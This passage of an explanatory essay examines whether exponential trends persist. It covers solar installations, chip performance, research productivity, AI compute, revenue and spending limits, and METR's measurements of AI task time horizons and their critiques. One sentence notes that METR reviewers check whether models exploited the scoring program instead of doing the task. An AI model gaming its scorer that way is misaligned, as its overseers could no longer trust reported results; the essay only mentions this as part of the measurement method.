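Growth in annual solar additions then slowed. RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established* (2026) reports that the industry group SolarPower Europe counted 664 gigawatts of new capacity in 2025. The IEA counted 605. By SolarPower Europe's figures, additions grew by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, and the group expects them to fall by 8% in 2026. pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026) reports that the research firm BloombergNEF expects a drop of 10.8%, to 584 gigawatts. This time the earlier forecasts had been too high. BloombergNEF had expected 753 gigawatts for 2026 in early 2025, and 649 in December 2025.

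Most of the change comes from China, which installed 57% of the world's new solar capacity in 2025. The BloombergNEF analyst Jenny Chase said in pv magazine's *BNEF flags potential global solar slowdown in 2026 as China cools* (2025) that China could not keep up its "breakneck pace", so the world market would probably flatten or shrink. The analytics firm GlobalData blames policy changes, above all China's move to market-based prices for solar electricity, and sees no weakening in solar's fundamentals, according to pv magazine's *Global solar installations face first annual decline in eight years* (2026).

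A fall in additions could mean that solar has just passed the inflection point of an S-curve, or it could be a temporary dip. If solar followed a logistic curve and additions peaked in 2025, capacity would be at half its ceiling. Capacity was about 3,000 gigawatts at the start of 2026, so the ceiling would be about 6,000. But according to Solarserver's *IEA erwartet Zubau der Photovoltaik bis 2031 um 3.600 Gigawatt* (2026), the IEA expects about 3,600 gigawatts of additions between 2026 and 2031, which would take the total past that ceiling. SolarPower Europe expects additions to grow again from 2027 and to reach 864 gigawatts a year by 2030. One bad year, caused mainly by one country's pricing rules, is too little evidence that solar is approaching a ceiling.

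The IEA's new projection has solar additions averaging about 600 gigawatts a year, close to its count for 2025, which implies linear growth in capacity. If it is right, solar will test Moore's law against Wright's. Nagy and colleagues could not fully separate the two because their data contained too few cases where production did not grow exponentially. Solar capacity tripled in the four years to early 2026, doubling about every two and a half years. At 600 gigawatts a year, the next doubling will take five years. Panel prices should then fall about half as fast as before under Wright's law, but at the same rate as before under Moore's law.

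### Computer chips

Some measures of computer chips have stopped improving exponentially, while others have continued. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, ran at 0.74 million cycles a second. By 2004 Intel was selling chips that ran at 3.8 billion, so clock speed had doubled about every 2.7 years. Twenty years later its fastest desktop chip reached 6.2 billion in short bursts, but it would have passed 600 billion if the old trend had continued.

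Heat ended the steady rise in chips' clock speeds. For decades, engineers could lower a chip's voltage whenever they made its transistors smaller, so they could fit more into the same area and run them faster without using more power. In the early 2000s they could no longer lower the voltage much, because very small transistors leak current, so running them faster would have overheated the chip.

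The number of transistors on a chip went on growing. Manufacturers used the extra ones to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. This helps with work that a programmer can divide into many parts to run at once, and does little for a program that must carry out its steps one after another. Someone who needed the second kind of program saw an exponential end in about 2004, and someone who counted transistors saw nothing unusual. (The computing that trains AI models divides very well, which is one reason AI developers' computing power could keep growing.)

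The growth in transistor counts is a series of S-curves. When leaking current threatened to stop transistors from shrinking further, manufacturers changed the insulating material inside them, and later changed their shape to include a fin that stood up from the chip. Unlike the makers of fast aircraft, they had customers who would pay for each new generation.

### The research behind a steady trend

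Keeping Moore's law going took more and more researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Chips are a clearer case than the whole American economy because their output is easy to count.

In the working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues write the growth rate as research productivity multiplied by the number of researchers. For chips, they assumed a constant growth rate of 35% a year from 1971 to 2014. They measured research effort by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers and dividing it by the wage of highly educated workers. Effort rose 18-fold while the growth rate stayed the same, so research productivity must have fallen by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

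The size of the increase depends on which spending counts as research on chips, and the paper's industry-wide estimates range from 8-fold to 26-fold. Missing records of early research would make the increase look too large, so the economists included firms that have since disappeared. But the records would have to omit a very large amount of early research to account for even the 8-fold increase.

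Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a blog comment on the paper, objects to treating exponential growth as the natural baseline. By its count, chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s. The next doubling would add as much density as all the earlier ones combined, so it is hardly surprising that a doubling takes about 25 times as many researchers as it did at the start. On this view, researchers have become enormously more productive when measured by the number of transistors they add instead of by percentage growth.

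Both descriptions are correct, and the economists admit that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. A forecast of exponential growth depends on the percentage growth rate. The straight line on the logarithmic chart of transistor counts depended on research effort that also grew exponentially, doubling about every ten years.

This makes such a trend less self-sustaining than it looks. If chip firms had frozen their research effort in 2014, and research productivity had kept falling by 6.8% a year, the growth rate would have halved in about ten years. If productivity falls with each doubling of density rather than with each year, the halving would have taken about fifteen years, because density would have doubled more slowly. Either way, chips would have kept improving, but no longer exponentially. Firms also can't keep raising their research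 effort at the old rate forever, because research that grows by 7% a year in an economy that grows by about 3% takes up a rising share of output.

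## What in AI is growing exponentially?

Like chipmakers, AI developers rely on inputs that grow exponentially, but AI's inputs are growing much faster. Most of the well-measured exponential growth in AI is in these inputs, which include computing power, data centres and researchers. AI companies' revenue has grown about as fast, but the capability of their models is much harder to measure.

### Compute and money

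Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. The table compares the growth of training compute with that of other inputs, as estimated by the research group Epoch AI. Most of the figures come from its dashboard *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, and those for company spending come from its *Our latest work*.

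| Input | Period | Growth in one year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | since 2020 | 5 times | 5.2 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2023 | about 6 times | under 5 months |
| | since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | since 2023 | 1.49 times | 1.7 years |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | since 2023 | 4 times | 6 months |
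| OpenAI's spending on compute | recent years | 3 times | 7.6 months |

Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of training a frontier model rises 3.5-fold a year. Each dollar buys about 1.49 times as much computing as it did a year earlier, so training compute should grow about 5.2-fold a year (3.5 × 1.49), which is close to the measured rate. On a logarithmic scale, about a quarter of that growth comes from better chips and the rest from higher spending.

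Epoch AI gives the fivefold figure a 90% interval of four to six, but the data have been thin since early 2025 because the leading companies publish little about their training runs. GPT-5 is one exception to the trend. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that OpenAI was short of time and chose to do more post-training on a smaller model. Post-training is the stage after a model has learned to predict text.

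Growth in chip sales has clearly slowed. Sales surged in 2023 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and since then their line on a logarithmic axis has been about half as steep. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI found that the signs of this were not statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The growth rate of the total computing power of all AI chips changes more slowly than that of sales. The total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, by Epoch AI's count, but Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that it had grown only 2.6-fold in a year. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will settle at the same rate. The chips' capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in the same year. This rate is different because the measure also takes account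 of memory and communication between chips.

### What more compute buys

Developers pretrain a language model by making it predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. They measure its error as the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. An error of 2.5 is equivalent to guessing among about 12 equally likely tokens, because e^2.5 is about 12.

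This error follows a scaling law over a wide range of compute:

error = E + A × C^(−α)

C is training compute, and A and α are constants. E is a floor that no amount of compute can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The remainder, A × C^(−α), is the reducible error. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) subtracted a floor of 1.9 from its models' errors and fitted a power law to the rest.

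Fits that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022 imply that the exponent α is only about 0.15. At that value, halving the reducible error takes about 100 times as much compute (2^(1/0.15)). The table shows a model with a floor of 1.7 and an initial error of 2.5.

| Compute | Reducible error | Total error | Years, if compute grows 5-fold a year | Years, if it grows 2.5-fold a year |
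|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 5.7 | 10.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 8.6 | 15.1 |

With compute growing fivefold a year, the reducible error falls by about 21% a year. This is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but the absolute reduction gets smaller each year. Without exponential growth in compute, progress would nearly stop. If compute grew each year by only its original amount, halving the error would take 99 years, and halving it again would take another 9,900.

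Each halving takes about 1,000 times the compute if the exponent α is 0.1, and 32 times if it is 0.2.

A small fall in prediction error can still make a model much more useful, so we cannot infer from the law how fast capability grows. Epoch AI combines many test results into a score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared. These models work through a problem step by step before answering. Exponentially growing inputs have therefore produced linear gains on this index, though that means little unless each point represents an equal step in capability.

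### OpenAI's error curve

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the log-perplexity of the company's pretrained models on its internal code. Log-perplexity is the same measure as the prediction error above. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A more recent model, which began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, scored about 0.76.

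The decline was very uneven. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the error barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell sharply in 2026. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those three years came from post-training and reasoning. Reasoning greatly improves a model's results without lowering its log-perplexity, so this measure doesn't reflect much of the improvement users noticed.

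OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent to automation. The researcher Toby Ord has suggested the curve's shape may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI had little test data its models had not trained on. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for that.

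The size of the improvement is hard to judge because nobody knows the floor for this data. If the floor is 0.3, the reducible error fell from 0.61 for GPT-4 to 0.46, which would take about 7 times as much compute, assuming α is 0.15. If the floor is 0.6, the reducible error fell from 0.31 to 0.16, which would take about 80 times as much.

### More from the same compute

Developers also find ways to reach the same level with less compute. If a new method needs only a third as much, researchers say that the developer's "effective compute" has tripled. Estimates of how fast this happens vary widely:

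| Source | What it estimates | Gain in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 2.8 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) | Meta's LLaMA models | 4 to 8 times |
| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |
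| Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* | All training, best guess | 10 times (2 to 50) |

Part of the difference comes from whether an estimate measures catching up or moving ahead. A developer can catch up by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. But someone had to train the larger model first, so high estimates for catching up are weak evidence of how fast better methods advance the frontier.

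In one case at the low end, a developer quoted by Simon Willison (2026) trained a model to match OpenAI's GPT-2 for about $73. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, so the cost fell about 2.5-fold a year, partly because hardware became cheaper.

Gundlach and colleagues offer evidence that the gains from better methods depend on growing compute. They removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much extra compute it then needed. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold gain over the LSTM, an older type of network, but the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Ho and colleagues' method had produced an estimate of 22,000-fold for the gain between 2012 and 2023.

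Most of the missing gain seems to appear only at large scale. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, has a steeper scaling law than the LSTM, so its advantage grows with compute. In the experiments, that advantage was about 6-fold at 10^15 operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Gundlach and colleagues also extrapolated their results to 2023 levels of compute. At that scale, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data produced 88% of the gain they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

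If this is right, some of the yearly "progress in methods" comes from growth in compute, which makes old discoveries more valuable. The weak point is the extrapolation from experiments below 10^18 operations to estimates that reach 10^23. The estimates also leave out most of the benefit of better training data, which Epoch AI thinks may explain the bulk of the gains.

### Revenue

Revenue has grown exponentially in the loose sense, but its growth rate keeps changing. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds up the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The total grew 3.1-fold in 2024, from $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion, and 4.7-fold in 2025, to $30 billion. By August 2026 it was $105 billion, a pace of about 7.5-fold a year.

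Anthropic's revenue shows how quickly an estimated growth rate can go out of date. Early in 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the company's revenue had grown 10-fold a year since reaching $1 billion, but only 7-fold a year since July 2025, and suggested that growth might have started to slow. Annualised revenue then rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a pace that would multiply it more than 100-fold in a year. By the end of July it had reportedly reached $65 billion, a growth rate of about 10-fold a year since March.

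The totals for the two companies are rough, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms while OpenAI counts only its own share. But accounting differences don't explain swings this large. You and Bye suggest that coding agents became good enough late in 2025 for many more customers to pay for them. A forecast depends more on whether similar thresholds lie ahead than on the latest growth rate.

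Even at threefold annual growth, You and Bye calculate, AI revenue would reach the size of the current world economy in about six years. They do not consider this a reasonable forecast, but it means that within six years either the growth must slow or AI must transform the economy.

### How long the inputs can grow

Spending sets a similar limit. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were expected to make nearly $700 billion in capital investments in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that this spending grows about 70% a year, which implies about $410 billion in 2025. Since the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.49-fold a year, 70% more money buys about 2.5 times as much computing power, which matches the measured growth in chip sales.

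Epoch AI expected all companies' capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Suppose the share is 1%, spending keeps growing 70% a year and world output grows 5% a year, including inflation. The share would then reach 7% in 2030, 29% in 2033 and more than 100% in 2036. The world now devotes about a quarter of its output to investment of every kind, so the trend would become practically impossible by about 2033.

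The leading developers can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, continued fourfold growth would require the whole industry to spend about 2.7 times as much each year. If that spending started at 1% of world output, it would reach 25% in less than four years.

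A single training run still needs only a small share of the computing power of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Assuming chips reach 40% of their top speed in practice, all the AI chips operating at the end of 2025 could have done that much work in about a day. The world's stock of chips is therefore unlikely to prevent larger runs soon, though developers also need chips for research and serving customers.

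Electricity is a more physical limit. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Five more years of tripling would bring the total to about 460 gigawatts, roughly the average electricity use of the United States today. OpenAI expects slower growth, to a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build and costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

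Chip-makers have their own bottlenecks. Epoch AI reported in March 2026 that these were advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together, and high-bandwidth memory in 2025. Demand also exceeded supply in early 2026, when the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30%.

Borrowing can postpone the financial limit. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the project. Investors lent $30 billion of this with a guarantee from the chip-maker Broadcom. They also lent $4.5 billion without one, at 8.5% interest. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, but such loans depend on revenue continuing to grow.

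### Slower inputs and better methods

Many researchers expect AI progress to slow when compute growth slows, because scaling laws link the two. Epoch AI says compute cannot keep growing at its current rate without a fundamental change in the world, though it does not predict a sudden "wall". Even if spending stayed level, companies would keep adding chips for years, and the chips would keep improving.

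Others expect better methods to make up the difference. Epoch AI observes that models improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027, as AI does more of the research.

Much of the disagreement is over whether methods would keep improving at the same pace if compute growth slowed. The table starts with compute growing 5-fold a year and better methods multiplying that by 3, so effective compute grows 15-fold a year. It shows how long effective compute would take to grow 100-fold, which is enough to halve the reducible error in the earlier example. In the last column, gains from methods shrink in proportion to compute growth, measured on a logarithmic scale.

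| Yearly growth in compute | Years, if methods keep their pace | Years, if methods depend on compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 2.5 times | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 1.49 times (level spending) | 3.1 | 6.9 |

If spending stayed level, progress would be a little over half as fast as now in one case and a quarter as fast in the other. The last column is probably too pessimistic, because developers can improve their data without larger training runs. But recent gains are weak evidence that methods can improve without more compute, since developers' total compute, including what they use for experiments, was still growing several-fold a year.

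## What does the doubling of AI task length measure?

The best-known evidence that AI's capability is growing exponentially, as its inputs are, is a chart from the nonprofit METR. METR rates each model by the length of the software tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In March 2025, METR reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Indian Express, AI researchers and Wall Street investors have since searched the chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or slowing down.

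METR calls this length the model's time horizon. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. METR explains on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that when AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. Solving a thousand one-hour problems wouldn't count as a thousand-hour task either, because a thousand people could take one each. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated program in which every repair uncovers a new fault.

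### From timed people to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks from three collections. The first has 66 small steps in software work that each take a person a few seconds. The second, HCAST, has tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that take from about a minute to 30 hours. The third, RE-Bench, has a few machine-learning research problems that take about eight hours each. Every task has written instructions and a program that scores the answer.

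METR first pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, with roughly the same instructions and tools as the models. About four people typically attempt each task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that one person finishes in 30 minutes and another in two hours counts as a one-hour task. For 29% of the tasks in the version Nguyen and Fithian studied, METR had no valid timing and used an expert's estimate instead.

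METR then connects a model to software that lets it run commands and use tools, and has it attempt each task six times without help. Reviewers check suspicious runs to see whether the model exploited the scoring program instead of doing the task.

The third step is to fit a curve that relates the model's success to the human time:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the time a human takes in minutes, and α and β are numbers that METR estimates for each model. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A higher α means a more capable model, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of t multiplies the odds by e^(−β). METR gives similar tasks less weight, so a family of nine similar tasks counts as much as three unrelated ones.

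At a 50% success rate, the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80%, the odds are four to one and their natural logarithm is about 1.386, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.386)/β).

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, makes a convenient example. METR originally put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, figures that tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. The first horizon is about 5.5 times the second, or 2.45 doublings. Over those doublings the logarithm of the odds changes by 1.386, so β is about 0.565. Since log₂ 137 is 7.1, α is about 4.01. These two numbers give the whole curve:

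| Human time | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 16 hours | 17% |

The same curve puts GPT-5's 99% horizon at about 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a single broken task could change the estimate a lot.

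A model's chance of success also varies widely among tasks of the same length as its 50% horizon. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the models. METR's curves imply that if repeated attempts at a task were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would have ended all in success or all in failure, but 83% did.

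*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's blog post announcing the paper, explains that the group chose to measure length because agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step. But length can't be all that makes a task hard. If GPT-5 had the same small chance of ruining its work in each minute's worth of a task, its success rate would halve with every 137 minutes of task length. It would then succeed on 9% of eight-hour tasks, about a third of what the fitted curve predicts. The curve falls more slowly because some long tasks are easy for the model and some short ones are beyond it.

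The gap between two models can depend on whether we compare their 50% or 80% horizons. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* lists a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model, about twice GPT-5's, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as GPT-5's. Some of this discrepancy is probably noise. In later work for METR, the statistician Alexander Barry gave all models the same β, which predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's original method. With a shared β, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two must double at the same rate. METR's separately fitted horizons have also followed very similar trends over the years.

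### The straight line and its slope

METR uses the models' release dates only in the last step, when it plots the horizons on a logarithmic axis and fits a line through the models that set a record when they came out. Nguyen and Fithian stress that the dates play no part in estimating the horizons. Shuffling the dates would leave every horizon the same, but the line would disappear. The logarithm in the formula only describes how one model's success changes with task length, so it doesn't create the line either. If horizons had risen by ten minutes a year, the same method would have shown it.

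The exponential growth in task length is an empirical finding. For models released from 2019 to March 2025, METR found that an exponential trend fitted the data much better than a linear or hyperbolic one.

The horizon's doubling time depends on the tasks and the period measured. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a January 2026 revision of the task set that added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The table compares the two versions and adds the estimate from November 2026.

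| Tasks | Models released | Doubling time | Confidence interval | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 170 | since 2019 | 196 days | 162–223 days | 3.6 times |
| | since 2023 | 165 days | 129–211 days | 4.6 times |
| | since 2024 | 109 days | not given | 10 times |
| Revised 228 | since 2019 | 196 days | not given | 3.6 times |
| | since 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 days | 6.9 times |
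| | since 2024 | 89 days | not given | 17 times |
| Longer tasks added, November 2026 | recent models | about 3.6 months | not given | 10 times |

The revision left the overall doubling time at 196 days, partly because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell by about a fifth, although METR was mostly measuring the same models again. The new tasks lowered its estimates for early models and raised those for recent ones. The estimate fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 for the first version of GPT-4, but rose from 138 minutes to 214 for GPT-5 and from 289 to 320 for Claude Opus 4.5.

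The measured doubling time depends on the choice of tasks. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the horizon grew 54-fold on the original tasks and 91-fold on the revised ones. Based on these two models alone, the doubling times are 5.6 and 5.0 months respectively. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and considers the revised set an improvement. There is no single correct mix of software tasks, so a doubling time quoted to the day is more precise than the method allows.

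METR's latest estimate comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the new suite, TH2, adds tasks that are more open-ended and others that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives a horizon of about a working week for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

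A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days. That is within the range METR gave in January for models since 2023, and longer than its figure for models since 2024. The November result therefore extends the recent trend to longer tasks, but is not evidence of a further speed-up.

It also provides a rough test of forecasts. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, most likely between 15 and 40 (about a working week). Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the trend since 2019 implied a little less than 20 hours, and that she raised her guess because recent growth seemed faster. Starting from five hours in late 2025, the more recent doubling time of 131 days gives about 35 hours a year later and a doubling time of 196 days gives 18, so the more recent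 trend did better. This is only one forecast, and METR changed the tasks in between.

### How long is the longest horizon?

The newest models' horizons are much less certain than the trend. The table gives estimates from the revised tasks. The last row is a later estimate, which Cotra reported in March 2026, shortly after METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Top of interval divided by bottom |
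|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (February 2025) | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours | 3.3 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 12.5 |

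The interval for Opus 4.6 covers 3.6 doublings, or nearly sixteen months of progress at the 131-day rate. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, including many that the model fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*), so it failed too few for METR to set a firm upper limit.

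METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of its task families, tasks and runs and refitting the curve each time. When a sample contains few tasks that the model failed, the curve falls to 50% only far beyond the longest task, so the estimated horizon is a long extrapolation. These samples make the interval extend much further upward than downward. David Rein of METR, quoted by Lee, calls the measurement "extremely noisy."

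Human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the other 26. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it noted there that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR added the longer tasks in TH2 because of this limit.

The ranking of two models is less uncertain than the wide intervals around their horizons imply, because all the models face largely the same tasks. If the suite contains unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon tends to rise together. Opus 4.6 was clearly ahead of earlier models, but METR couldn't tell whether it was slightly above the trend or far above it, and Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be a statistical artefact.

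### Ten times longer is not always ten times harder

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the revised set of 228 tasks, with results from 26 models. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each exam question's difficulty together, and treated the models as students and the tasks as questions.

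In the simpler of their two versions, the formula becomes:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It is the same for every model and can take any smooth shape that never falls. METR's formula is the special case in which f is a straight line. The second version also lets individual tasks and families of similar tasks be harder or easier than their length suggests.

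The data form a curve that is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A software task that takes a person half an hour is barely harder for these models than one that takes two minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

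To check that the bend wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both versions were more accurate than the straight line on all twelve measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era, and some of the new horizons for these models were outside METR's 95% intervals. The bend made almost no difference for the strongest models.

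The 50% horizon is the human time at which a task's difficulty matches the model's ability. Where the curve is flat, difficulty barely rises with human time, so a small gain in ability moves the horizon a long way. With the corrected curve, models jump across the range from 2 to 30 minutes, partly because tasks in that range differ little in difficulty.

METR's line stays straight through this range. Nguyen and Fithian found that their ability scores, α, matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly after rescaling (R² = 0.996). METR's straight-line formula uses a model's results on every task, most of them outside the flat stretch, so it measures general ability on the suite and expresses it in minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and they think such a score is worth having, but they think it shouldn't be called a time horizon if the relation between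 time and difficulty isn't a straight line. Whether such a score can meaningfully "double" is a separate problem.

Their result matters more for what comes next, because the scale may not stay regular above 30 hours, the length of their longest task. If difficulty levels off again somewhere between a day and a month of human work, horizons will lengthen quickly through that range even if the models improve no faster than before. If difficulty rises steeply there, horizons will seem to stall even though the models are improving at the same rate. Their data end before TH2, so they don't show which of these effects, if either, influences the 3.6-month doubling time.

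### Unrealistic tasks and unusual people

Nguyen and Fithian assume that METR's tasks resemble real work and that its figures for how long they take people are sound. Nathan Witkin disputes both assumptions in his January 2026 essay *Against the METR graph*. He argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

His argument about the tasks starts from a list of their features that METR itself published. A program scores every answer, so the tasks can't be very open-ended or depend on judgement. The models don't have to cooperate or compete with anyone. They seldom have to conserve a scarce resource, a single mistake seldom ruins the task, and the environment rarely changes unless the model changes it. Real work often differs in all these ways.

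METR accepts most of this. It calls its tasks "cleaner" than real economically valuable work, and says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced employee's job. It also reports that AI succeeds substantially less often when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it.

The tasks' lack of realism affects how long the measured time horizon is, but there is less evidence that it affects how fast the horizon doubles. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for messiness and found that models did worse on the messier ones, but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. METR has also found similar exponential trends in other fields, with very different horizons. But even the messiest tasks Kwa and colleagues compared had answers a program could score, so the comparison can't rule out slower progress on work that a program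 can't score.

Witkin's second objection is that METR bases its human times on "an exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers." METR describes the people it timed as professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. That supports his point that they aren't typical, though timing skilled people should make the horizons shorter.

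METR thinks its times are probably also too long because the people it hires don't know the project. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real problems from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. At that rate, a task that takes a newcomer 12 hours might take someone familiar with the code 40 minutes to two and a half hours. METR therefore recommends thinking of a horizon as the time a new hire or a freelancer would need.

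Even if everyone METR timed took three times too long, the doubling time would be the same. It would change only if people were too slow by a larger or smaller factor on longer tasks.

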